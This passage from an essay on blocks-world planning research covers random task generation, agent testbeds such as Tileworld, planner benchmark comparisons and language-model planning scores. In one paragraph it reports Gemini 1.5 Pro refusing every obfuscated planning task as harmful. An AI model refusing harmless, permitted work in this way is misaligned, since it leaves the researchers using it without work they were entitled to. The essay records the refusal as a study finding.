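| One stack of three | 6 | 46.2% | 25.0% |

Any of the six placement orders can end with all three blocks on the table, but only one can produce a particular tower. The flat arrangement is therefore four times as likely as any given tower of three. With ten blocks, it is 512 times as likely as any given tower of ten. This generator produces too many low stacks and too few tall ones, and blocks in low stacks get in each other's way less often.

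*Blocks World Revisited* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 2001) gives a method for generating random arrangements so that all are equally likely. It weights each choice by the number of complete arrangements that the choice leaves open. With three blocks, A is on the table in 7 of the 13 arrangements, on B in 3 and on C in 3, so the program chooses these positions with probabilities 7/13, 3/13 and 3/13. If A goes on B, the program treats the two as a single block from then on. That pair and C have 3 possible arrangements, and the program chooses one of them with equal probability. The tower with A on B on C then has a probability of 3/13 × 1/3 = 1/13, the same as every other arrangement.

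For larger numbers, a program can calculate the weights without listing any arrangements. Let s(n) be the number of arrangements of n blocks, and c(n) the number in which one particular block is clear. Starting from s(0) = c(0) = 1, we have:

- c(n) = s(n−1) + (n−1)·c(n−1)
- s(n) = c(n) + (n−1)·s(n−1)

A clear block is either alone on the table or on one of the n−1 others, which would be clear without it. This gives the formula for c(n). Turning every stack upside down shows that c(n) is also the number of arrangements in which a particular block is on the table. In the remaining arrangements, the block is on one of the n−1 others, and treating the two as a single block gives the formula for s(n). For four blocks, c(4) is 34 and s(4) is 73, so the first block should go on the table with probability 34/73. *Random Blocksworld State Generator*, by ztangent, uses these counts in a short program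 based on the 2001 method and corrects a small bug in the published pseudocode.

### How well fast methods do

With a fair sample, an experimenter can compare a fast method's plans with the shortest ones. Slaney and Thiébaux did this in a 1996 study, which they summarise in *Selected papers on planning*, for several methods whose plans are guaranteed to be at most twice the optimal length. They showed that each method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, and their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second. On average the plans were much closer to optimal than guaranteed, and the methods differed little from one another.

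The simplest method puts all the misplaced blocks on the table and then builds the goal stacks. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) cites Slaney and Thiébaux's finding that its plans are about 1.22 times the optimal length, for tasks with up to a hundred blocks. A rough calculation suggests the ratio is this low because almost all the blocks are misplaced, and even the best plan has to move about half of them twice. A random arrangement of a hundred blocks has about ten stacks, so the simple method moves about 90 blocks down and about 90 up, for a total of about 180 moves. Dividing by 1.22 gives an optimal plan of nearly 150 moves.

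Slaney and Thiébaux conjectured that, as the number of blocks grows without limit, the simplest method might be as good on average as an optimal one. If so, almost every block in a very large random task has to move twice, and choosing moves carefully saves hardly any moves. This is compatible with NP-hardness, because a method can be close to optimal on average even when finding the exact optimum is very hard in some cases.

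Finding the exact optimum is often manageable too. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program, BWOPT, that finds optimal plans and works well with up to about 150 blocks. Planners without special knowledge of blocks did much worse. *Planning by Rewriting* tested IPP, a general planner, on 25 random tasks at each of several sizes, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. IPP solved 11 of the 20-block tasks in under 100 seconds, ran out of time on the other 14, and solved none of the larger tasks. It also minimised the number of time steps, each of which could include several actions, so its plans often contained more actions than necessary.

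The number of blocks is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is. When the aim is a shortest plan, hard tasks must contain overlapping deadlocks, where a detour that helps in one place competes with a detour that helps in another. Difficulty also depends on how many facts the goal contains. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) describes a search that discards a new state unless it contains a pair of facts that have not occurred together before. This search quickly finds a shortest plan when the goal is a single fact such as "B on C". When the goal can contain any number of facts, no fixed combination size guarantees this, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

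*Planning by Rewriting* also gives a reason to be careful with samples of test tasks. The paper tests a planner that starts with the plan from the table method and improves it with two rules. The planner solved all 350 test tasks. The optimal plan lengths were unknown for the larger tasks, so the experimenters estimated them by dividing the length of the starting plans by 1.22. On average, the planner's plans were slightly shorter than this estimate. No plan can be shorter than the optimal one, so the estimate must have been too high for these tasks. The paper suggests that there were too few test tasks or that the random generator was skewed.

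### The defence of toy domains

By the 1990s many planning researchers had moved on to problems that looked more practical. Slaney and Thiébaux joked in 1997 that colleagues might take them for cranks because they weren't "obsessed with truck schedules like everybody else". They replied that "it is not enough to complain that planning problems are hard". Researchers also have to find out why the problems are hard and what makes many of them manageable anyway. A small artificial domain is good for this because it allows both theorems and systematic experiments.

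*Blocks World Revisited* welcomed the shift toward real applications but objected to the "fashionable disparagement" of toy domains that came with it. It blamed the domains' bad reputation largely on researchers, who had understood the blocks world only superficially and so had designed poor experiments and learned little from the results.

Researchers used the blocks world for two decades before anyone proved what made its shortest plans hard to find, and experts disagreed about a case they all thought obvious. A biased problem generator or an unsuitable baseline can spoil an experiment in any domain, but in the blocks world researchers can find the error and calculate its size. In 2018, Asai still thought the domain had useful lessons for people analysing modern planners.

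The defence is weaker against someone like Agre, who complained that convenient toy problems might have little to do with everyday activity. Even a fair sample of blocks-world tasks represents only the blocks world. Gupta and Nau's story about the bakery and the dairy makes it plausible that competing side effects also cause trouble elsewhere, but we would have to study truck schedules to find out how much trouble they cause there.

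On a blocks-world benchmark, a valid plan is weak evidence of planning ability, because the table method always produces one and a language model may have learned to use it. Plan length is better evidence, provided that the tasks come from a known distribution and the comparison includes the simple methods. A planner that averages 1.22 times the optimal length on uniformly random tasks does no better than the simple method of putting the misplaced blocks on the table and building from there.

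## Can a simulated test world show which agent design is better?

A planner can take as long as it needs when nothing else moves the blocks. If the blocks move during planning, a slow search for a short plan may lose more time than the short plan saves. Around 1990, researchers built several small, changing worlds to find out how an agent should divide its time between planning and acting. They soon disagreed about whether the results would hold outside those worlds.

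### Tileworld

Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented in 1990, is a grid with a simulated robot, tiles, holes and obstacles. The robot moves one cell at a time and can push a tile ahead of it. A hole may cover several cells, and each tile fills one of them. The robot scores points when it has filled the whole hole, and its only goal is to score as many points as possible. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear during a run, so a hole may vanish while the robot is pushing a tile toward it.

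Pollack described Tileworld at a workshop on benchmarks at NASA's Ames Research Center in June 1990. Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991), in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, reprint her slides, one of which compares the grid to a building in which a robot makes deliveries:

| Tileworld | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| a hole appears | somebody requests a delivery |
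| the hole | the destination |
| a tile | the message or object to deliver |
| the grid | the hallways |
| simulator time | real time |

The experimenter can adjust how fast and how unpredictably the world changes, and how much the holes differ in difficulty and value. Deadlines can be hard, so that a hole suddenly disappears, or soft, so that it gradually loses value.

The agent normally continues with its current plan, and stops to deliberate only if a new opportunity passes a certain threshold. The experimenter can also change this threshold, the method of deliberation, and how much the agent can do in the time it takes to think. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment, so in her slides Pollack set a more ambitious goal than finding one best design. She wanted a rule that would give the best settings for an agent, based on the features of its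 environment and any features of the agent that were fixed.

### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff reported a well-known experiment of this kind in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They removed the tiles from Tileworld, so that an agent scored a hole's value just by reaching it, and compared agents that differed in how long they kept to a plan. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious agent makes a new plan after every step.

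Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness as

points scored ÷ total value of all the holes that appeared

An agent that reached every hole in time would have an effectiveness of 1. Dividing by the total lets the experimenters compare runs with different numbers of holes. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long the agent took to plan.

An invented example shows why both settings matter. Suppose a hole is six steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 6 = 8 units, while the cautious agent plans before each step and arrives after 6 × (2 + 1) = 18. If the hole lasts for 12 units, only the bold agent scores.

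Now suppose the hole vanishes just after the first step. The cautious agent finds out the next time it plans, while the bold agent walks five more steps to an empty cell. The bold agent also walks past any better hole that opens along the way. If planning took no time, checking for such changes would not slow the cautious agent down.

The experiments followed this pattern. All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, and cautious agents did better in quickly changing ones if planning was quick enough. Slower planning favoured the bold agents. Kinny and Georgeff also found that a bold agent did better if it made a new plan whenever its target disappeared, because it avoided a useless walk to the missing target without having to plan at every step.

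An experiment at only one rate of change could have shown that bold agents do better or that cautious agents do, depending on the rate, and either result would have been correct for that rate. The proof about the stacking agent in GOAL could not have revealed this pattern, because it assumes that moves take no time and that only the agent moves blocks.

### The debate of 1993

Steve Hanks, Pollack and Paul Cohen reviewed the new testbeds in *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (1993). They all wanted more careful experiments but disagreed about how much could be learned from simple worlds, and the article ends with a debate between them.

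Hanks was the most sceptical, and Paul Cohen (1995) quotes his verdict on two Tileworld experiments in *Ecological Validity*, a section of Cohen's textbook on experimental methods. He thought the agents were not significant progress in themselves, because their planning method was "feasible only because the testbed is so simple". The agents had at most four actions to choose from, none of which had indirect effects. They had complete and perfect information without spending any resources to get it, and their goals were all alike and hardly interfered with one another.

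The experiments could therefore matter only if they helped someone design a more interesting agent. For that, Hanks wanted an argument that the features under study can be considered in isolation, so that the conclusions still apply without the simplifications.

His demand is a serious problem for the result about bold and cautious agents. Caution seems to have little downside when agents get accurate information without spending time on it. A real robot has to spend time looking before it can replan, which would favour boldness, and faulty sensors might lead a cautious robot to abandon a good plan because it wrongly detected that a hole had vanished. The general pattern could still hold, but caution would probably start to outperform boldness at a different rate of change.

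Pollack defended simplified systems as a way to find out which features of an agent suit which features of a world. At the NASA workshop she had compared Tileworld with Phoenix, a more realistic testbed from Cohen's group at the University of Massachusetts. In Phoenix, simulated bulldozers fight forest fires on a map of Yellowstone National Park, and the fires spread according to wind, slope, moisture and vegetation. Pollack complained that Phoenix was complex, was tied to firefighting and lacked well-defined measures of success. But by mid-1990 Cohen's group had run more than two thousand episodes on it, so large experiments were possible even in a complicated world.

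*Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* points out that Phoenix lets an experimenter build complex and changing worlds but offers no general way to measure how complex or changeable they are, and that Tileworld has the same defect to some extent. This makes Pollack's rule harder to apply in practice. To use it for an office robot, a designer needs to know how fast the office changes, measured on the same scale used for the grid.

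Cohen supported controlled experiments but also took Hanks's worry seriously. In Cohen's textbook, a character named Fred objects that AI programs are too complicated for simple experiments. His friend Abigail answers that people are complicated too, and that psychologists manage by using random sampling to turn most uncontrolled factors into noise. Cohen sides with Abigail on this, but he agrees with Fred that a well-controlled experiment can be irrelevant because it lacks what psychologists call ecological validity, the ability to show how people behave in the real world. Their standard example of the problem is flashing an image for a tiny fraction of a second, which hardly ever happens in ordinary life.

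Cohen thought the best protection was to start from a research question that other people also want answered. This helps a researcher avoid pointless experiments, but it doesn't meet Hanks's demand, since the answer to a good question can still depend on the simplicity of the grid.

Cohen gave a better answer in *Benchmarks Are Not Enough*, a position paper he wrote with Adele Howe for the NASA workshop. They complained that AI researchers treated evaluation as a demonstration of performance, of the kind John McCarthy reportedly called "look Ma, no hands". A benchmark standardises the demonstration but doesn't show why a system performed as it did. Cohen and Howe wanted experimenters to measure both performance and the factors they believed caused it, and to test that belief against alternatives.

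Kinny and Georgeff's experiment fits this description quite well. The factor is how long an agent keeps to its plan, the performance is its effectiveness, and the proposed cause is the balance between time lost in planning and time lost in following outdated plans. Varying how long planning takes tests that explanation. The explanation is easier to apply elsewhere than the scores, because a warehouse engineer can measure how long planning takes and how soon plans go out of date. Hanks could still object that something absent from the grid matters more in the warehouse.

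### Too simple, and therefore too hard

Hanks worried that simple worlds make agents look better than they are. David Chapman, who had written Blockhead, argued at the NASA workshop that such worlds can also make acting needlessly hard. He called toy domains "too hard because they are too simple" in his position paper, which Drummond and colleagues reprint.

Chapman's reason was that simplifying a domain removes the structure that makes action possible. He and Philip Agre had promoted domains that were complex, uncertain and fast-changing, but he now thought it a mistake to describe domains only by their difficulties. If all we know about a world is that it is uncertain and changes quickly, an agent can do little except search by brute force.

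He made the same complaint about artificial randomness. Experimenters usually add uniform or simply patterned noise, which an agent can only work around. In the real world, most uncertainty comes from not knowing enough, and an agent can exploit regularities even without understanding their causes. In an office, for instance, most delivery requests might come from two desks just after the morning post, and a robot that learned this could wait nearby. If holes open at random all over a grid, learning of this kind doesn't help, so an experiment there would rank the learning robot no higher than one that cannot learn.

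Chapman listed some of the helpful features that his own game-playing programs, Pengi and Sonja, relied on:

- Objects move only a short distance in the time the program takes to react.
- Most objects have nothing to do with the current task.
- The important objects are easy to spot, because they move or have a distinctive colour or position.
- What an object looks like is a good guide to what it will do next.

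He admitted that he could not be sure which features mattered without studying many domains. His evidence came from video games, which are artificial too. Blockhead is something of a counterexample to his slogan, since it worked by exploiting regularities in a toy domain. His practical advice, which holds up better, is that no single domain can be an accurate benchmark, so researchers need a collection of domains with a range of resources and difficulties, and should judge an agent design by its versatility.

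### Robots or software

Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at MIT, was more hostile to simulation. One of his slides at the workshop included a colleague's joke that simulations "are doomed to succeed". Brooks also thought that simulations provide too little sensory input, that moving from them to worlds with more input is hard, and that they draw researchers to the wrong problems.

Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), writes that early mobile robots worked in specially prepared surroundings where almost nothing moved. Experiments with Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s, included a "gremlin" that secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. For the Stanford Cart, the only thing that changed was the angle of the sun, and the moving shadows made it lose track of its position. Researchers had assumed that they could deal with changing surroundings once they had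 solved the static case, but according to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of these systems to do so. He concluded that a real test of ideas about intelligence requires a complete agent with real sensors in a changing environment.

This history is good evidence against leaving change out of a test world at first and adding it later, but it is weaker evidence against Tileworld, which changes from the start. Tileworld's lack of real perception is a stronger objection, because the simulator gives the agent the kind of information that early robots used most of their computing time to obtain.

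In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepted the call for complete agents in real environments but denied that they had to be physical robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and a program can act in it by issuing commands. He called such programs softbots. His reply appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 14, No. 4) as the testbed debate.

Etzioni's case for software agents was partly practical. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal welcome the move from block stacking to real tasks, but note that the preparatory work can be staggering. Software agents cost less to build than robots and are easier to experiment with. Etzioni also argued that robotics draws researchers into the mechanics of vision and movement at the expense of central questions in AI. Work on a softbot for the UNIX operating system had led his group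 to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to mix planning with action.

Hanks had complained that the Tileworld agents had complete information. The UNIX softbot lacked complete information without anyone having to design its environment that way. But an experimenter has less control over a working computer system than over Tileworld, and may find it hard to double the rate of change while keeping everything else the same. What counts as peripheral is also debatable, since Brooks thought perception and movement were a large part of intelligence.

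### How far the rankings of planners move

After 1998, competitions made it common to compare planners on large sets of benchmark problems in PDDL. In the first competition, four planners each led on some measure in one of the two rounds, and the judges of the second, in 2000, said they could not name a best planner. Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, tested how much such comparisons depend on choices that experimenters usually treat as harmless. They ran 13 versions of seven planners on 2,057 problems and identified the planners only by letters because they did not want to declare a winner.

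For nine of the versions, results on the problems their developers had used while building them could be compared with results on the rest. Eight of the nine did significantly better on the problems their developers had used. Excluding runs that reached the time limit, planner H solved 85% of those problems and 26% of the others.

Howe and Dahlman then drew sets of domains at random from about 60, ten times for each size of set, and ranked the planners by how many problems they solved. The 13 versions form 78 pairs:

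| Domains in each set | Pairs in which the same planner was ahead all ten times |
|---|---|
| 5 | 21 (27%) |
| 10 | 20 (26%) |
| 20 | 40 (51%) |
| 30 | 44 (56%) |

Even with half the domains, only a little over half the pairs of planners always kept the same order. The other pairs did not all reverse order, since some involved ties.

Random selection prevents an experimenter from choosing favourable problems, but it doesn't correct a bias in the whole collection. Howe and Dahlman suspected that theirs contained too many delivery problems. They also cite Slaney and Thiébaux's finding that the best-known blocks-world benchmark problems are untypical because they need only short plans and their optimal solutions are easy to find. In the related field of factory scheduling, Howe's group had found the failure Hanks warned about, where performance on the standard benchmarks did not carry over to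 problems with a realistic structure.

For each of 410 competition problems, Howe and Dahlman made ten new versions by shuffling the order of the actions in the domain description and of the preconditions within each action. In the blocks world, this could mean listing "hand-empty" before "clear(x)". Reordering does not change which plans are valid, but it affected every planner. The least sensitive planner solved 14 problems in some versions but not in others, and the two most sensitive each did so for 167 problems, or 41%.

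Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. Howe and Dahlman did not repeat the runs with other limits, but looked at how long the planners took to finish. Most either succeeded or gave up quickly, and the median time to a solution was under five seconds for every planner. Any limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same results, so the common assumption that the exact limit matters little was reasonable for these problems. Changing to a slower computer with half the memory reduced the number of problems solved by at most 7%.

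Which planner ranks first depends on the measure of success. Planner C solved the most problems, but when plan lengths differed, its plan was never the shortest. Planner F, whose designers had aimed for short plans, found the shortest most often. *AI Agents That Matter* raises a similar problem with agents built on language models. If an evaluation ignores cost, researchers have an incentive to build extremely expensive agents just to top a leaderboard.

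The counts of solved problems are slightly uncertain. Howe and Dahlman accepted each planner's own report of success, although they found that some of the reported plans would not work. Some planners wrote their plans in formats that the competition's checking program could not read, so one of the article's 15 recommendations is to standardise the format.

The first recommendation repeats what Howe and Cohen urged in 1990, that researchers should design each experiment around a hypothesis. They should state in advance where they expect a new planner to do better and why, and choose the problems, rival planners and measures accordingly. If they claim only that a new method helps with deliveries, a test on delivery problems is fair, and failure in the blocks world is not evidence against the claim.

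## Can language models solve the blocks world?

The planners that Howe and Dahlman ranked were all search programs. Since 2022, researchers have also given planning tasks to large language models, which write a plan the way they write any other answer. The early models failed on most tasks with three to five blocks. By 2026, the best models solved more blocks-world tasks than leading classical planners on a test set whose tasks had up to 477 blocks. It is less clear what ability those scores reflect.

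### PlanBench

Many early claims that language models could plan came from everyday tasks such as kitchen chores, where a model might only be repeating something from its training text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stricter benchmark built from two domains used in planning competitions, the blocks world and a delivery domain named Logistics.

A program generates each task in PDDL and translates it into English with fixed templates. The prompt lists the four actions and their rules, shows one solved example and ends with a new task. The model writes its plan with one action per line. Another program translates the plan back into PDDL, and a plan checker tests whether it is valid. If that program can't extract a plan from the answer, it counts as wrong.

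The main test set, Blocksworld, has 600 tasks with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans take between 2 and 16 actions. Even with five blocks, a search program can look through all 866 possible states of the blocks and hand almost instantly.

PlanBench also includes questions that don't require finding a plan. Here are some of the scores that Valmeekam and colleagues reported for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and for the older InstructGPT-3:

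| Task | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 6.8% | 34.3% |
| Write a shortest plan | 5.8% | 33.0% |
| Judge whether a plan is valid, and find the fault if not | 12.0% | 58.6% |
| Predict the state after a sequence of actions | 0.6% | 31.8% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 6.6% | 48.1% |

Later models have scored far higher, but the table suggests why GPT-4 planned so badly. It correctly predicted the result of a sequence of actions less than a third of the time, and a system that loses track of the blocks can't plan reliably, however well it searches. People make mistakes on these tasks too. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human baseline of 70% for finding a shortest plan.

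One of GPT-4's valid plans was longer than necessary. The yellow block was on the orange one, the red block was on the blue one, and the goal was to have orange on red. Four actions are enough, two to put yellow on the table and two to put orange on red. GPT-4 used six because it also put the red block on the table first. This looks like the table method of unstacking everything first, but one plan isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 was following it.

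### Mystery Blocksworld

Words such as "block" and "pick up" can let a model draw on what it has read about stacking things. To measure how much this helps, PlanBench includes obfuscated versions of its tasks, which replace the meaningful names with unrelated words or random strings but keep the structure. The version with unrelated words is called Mystery Blocksworld.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* gives an example of the blocks world with its actions and facts renamed. The actions are called Attack, Feast, Succumb and Overcome. Attack is the ordinary action of picking up a block, which requires that the block is clear and on the table and that the hand is empty. In the renamed version, "province" and "planet" must be true of the object, and "harmony" must be true. After the action, "pain" is true of the object, which means that the hand is holding the block. The renaming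 makes no difference to a classical planner.

Language models did much worse on the Mystery tasks than on the ordinary ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that with a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 ordinary tasks but only 26 of the Mystery ones. Without an example, it solved 210 ordinary tasks and one Mystery task. Of the models of this generation, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on the ordinary tasks, solving 62.6%, and none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

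A person could translate the strange words into ordinary ones, solve the task and translate the plan back. Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation in the prompt, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the tasks. This is good evidence that GPT-4's difficulty went beyond working out what the words stood for. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused all the Mystery tasks on the grounds that answering would be harmful, so the researchers gave it no score. Counting the refusals as failures would have measured the model's caution about words like "attack" rather than its ability to plan.

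Mystery Blocksworld changes all the names at once. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the kinds of fact gradually. They tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on 40 tasks at each stage. The model wrote valid plans for 27 tasks with the ordinary names and for 16 when all of them had changed. It never refused, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions. The shortest plans stayed the same, so the names alone caused the drop, though 40 tasks give only a rough estimate of its size.

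### Teaching a procedure by example

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks for intermediate steps or includes solved examples with the reasoning written out. A model that learns the procedure behind the examples should be able to apply it to larger tasks. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* on very easy tasks in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

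The prompts ranged from general advice to instructions for this one kind of task. The examples used small stacks, while the 261 test tasks had towers of 3 to 20 blocks:

| Content of the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" added | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples explaining why each action is legal | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
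| Examples explaining the table method | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples explaining how to build a tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the narrowest prompt brought a large improvement. But in their results, examples of the table method, which applies to every task in the elementary blocks world, helped GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo nearly as much as the narrowest prompt did, and helped Claude 3 Opus more.

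The results for larger towers are better evidence that the models had not learned a procedure. With every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. One possible explanation is that small errors accumulate. A tower of 20 blocks takes 38 actions, so a model that got each action right 98% of the time would finish fewer than half of them.

Stechly and colleagues checked this explanation in another toy environment, long arithmetic expressions with one-digit numbers. There are only 118 possible single steps, and every model they tried answered all of them correctly when asked about each separately. Accuracy still collapsed on long expressions. Errors in the single steps therefore can't explain the collapse, unless a step that is easy by itself becomes harder within a long expression.

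Examples can work better when they address a model's actual mistakes. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to find a path between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. Without examples, only 16% of its paths stayed on the grid and avoided the walls, and none reached the goal. Adding 20,000 characters of complete solved examples raised the success rate to 9%. Kumar and Cohen then found the first illegal step in each failed attempt and added the correct answer for that step to the prompt. With about 2,000 characters of these corrections, drawn from 60 training tasks, the success rate was 89%. They report similar gains on tasks with five blocks. For these models, which were not the strongest available in 2026, much of the difficulty was in applying the stated rules rather than choosing among legal moves.

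### What changed with o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added the Logistics results below. The prompts for these scores contained no solved examples.

| Test set | Number of tasks | Solved by o1-preview |
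|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same tasks with random strings as names | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics with random strings as names | 200 | 52% |

The original test set had become so easy that it no longer distinguished good planners from very good ones. But Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so its tasks or answers may have been in the models' training text, a problem called contamination. To guard against this, the researchers generated new names from random strings. Earlier models had solved none of the tasks in this form, so 37.3% was a real advance. The fall from 52.8% is harder to interpret, because the researchers also replaced the English descriptions with PDDL. Contamination, the random names and the new format could each have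 contributed.

The larger tasks needed between 20 and 40 actions, and o1-preview solved few that needed 28 or more. The amount it reasoned levelled off on harder tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited its reasoning, which may explain some of the failures.

They also made 100 ordinary tasks unsolvable by adding a contradictory requirement to each goal. The model identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and gave a complete but useless plan for the other 54. With random names it recognised 16%, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that none of the four models it tested recognised any unsolvable Blocksworld task when asked for a whole plan in advance.

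### Tasks with hundreds of blocks

The o1 scores no longer describe the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder tasks. The results extend to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have memorised the answers. The blocks-world tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some have plans of more than a thousand actions.

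Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and could not use tools such as a programming language. A program named VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted as a solution, however long.

For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They chose LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Scorpion Maidu solved the most tasks, 234 out of 360, against 227 for DecStar and 204 for LAMA. The table compares Scorpion Maidu with two of the language models. "Obfuscated" means that random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

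| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
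| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners when the tasks used ordinary names, and nearly as many as the best planner when the names were random. GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA on the tasks with ordinary names but solved about a quarter fewer with random names. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, dropped about 41%, from 157 tasks to 93. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random names, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either kind.

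Small differences in the table mean little, because each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on Transport with random names than with ordinary ones, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 35 ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 39 obfuscated ones. Meaningless names are unlikely to make a task easier, so scores in one domain can probably shift by several tasks from run to run. A lead of 34 to 29 over Scorpion Maidu in the blocks world is therefore weak evidence at best. The conclusion that the strongest models now compete with good classical planners is much better supported, since it rests on 360 tasks and more than one model.

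### What the Blocksworld score leaves open

A score of 34 out of 45 is poor compared with the table method, which would solve every task in this Blocksworld test set without any search.

The classical planners did worse because they were given only the rules of the blocks world. A general planner also usually starts by listing every action the objects allow. With 477 blocks, stacking and unstacking alone give 454,104 possible actions, so the planner may run out of time or memory on a task that a short program written for the blocks world could solve easily.

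Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost certainly seen the blocks world in its training text, and the prompt for the ordinary tasks named the domain. Corrêa and colleagues read the Gemini models' reasoning and found that the models often used the table method, which can beat a general planner without search. Even when new tasks prevent a model from recalling answers, it can still recall a method.

Obfuscation replaces a task's familiar words but doesn't hide the structure of its rules. In the reasoning it wrote for the obfuscated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so it could use whatever it knew about those domains. It solved 31 obfuscated Blocksworld tasks, which shows that it doesn't need familiar words, a large improvement on GPT-4, but not that it can solve an unfamiliar problem.

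The other four domains provide better evidence. Gemini's reasoning never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner once the names had changed. These are the totals for the 180 obfuscated tasks in those domains:

| System | Solved |
|---|---|
| DecStar | 142 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 134 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 129 |
| LAMA | 112 |

In the domains Gemini could not identify once the names were changed, it solved 7 fewer tasks than the 141 it had solved with ordinary names. In the four domains it recognised, it also solved 7 fewer, down from 104. If its success had depended mainly on identifying the domain, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it could not identify.

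This argument relies on what Gemini wrote, but Stechly and colleagues note that a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Gemini may therefore have used a resemblance that it didn't write down.

A more serious problem is that a domain can be easy to solve even if the model doesn't recognise it. Childsnack and Spanner account for 84 of the 134 successes, and Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do particularly well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. Gemini could have worked out the pattern for one child or one spanner and then repeated it. In Miconic, carrying one passenger at a time always works, yet Gemini failed on ten obfuscated tasks while the planners solved all 45. Since some Miconic plans run to more than a thousand actions, Gemini may have found the right method but made a mistake in carrying it out.

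Working out a repeatable method from unfamiliar rules is still an impressive ability, and for many practical purposes it would be more useful than search. But it differs from choosing well among moves that interfere with one another. Sokoban is a better test of the latter, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks with ordinary names and 14 without them, fewer than any of the three planners, although it recognised the domain both times.

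The results support the claim that the best language models can write valid plans, including long ones, across a range of domains and even when familiar names are removed. They give much less support to the claim that the models search as classical planners do. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so they did not test whether the models could find a shortest plan, which is the hard part of the blocks world. They acknowledge that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

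### Costs and guarantees

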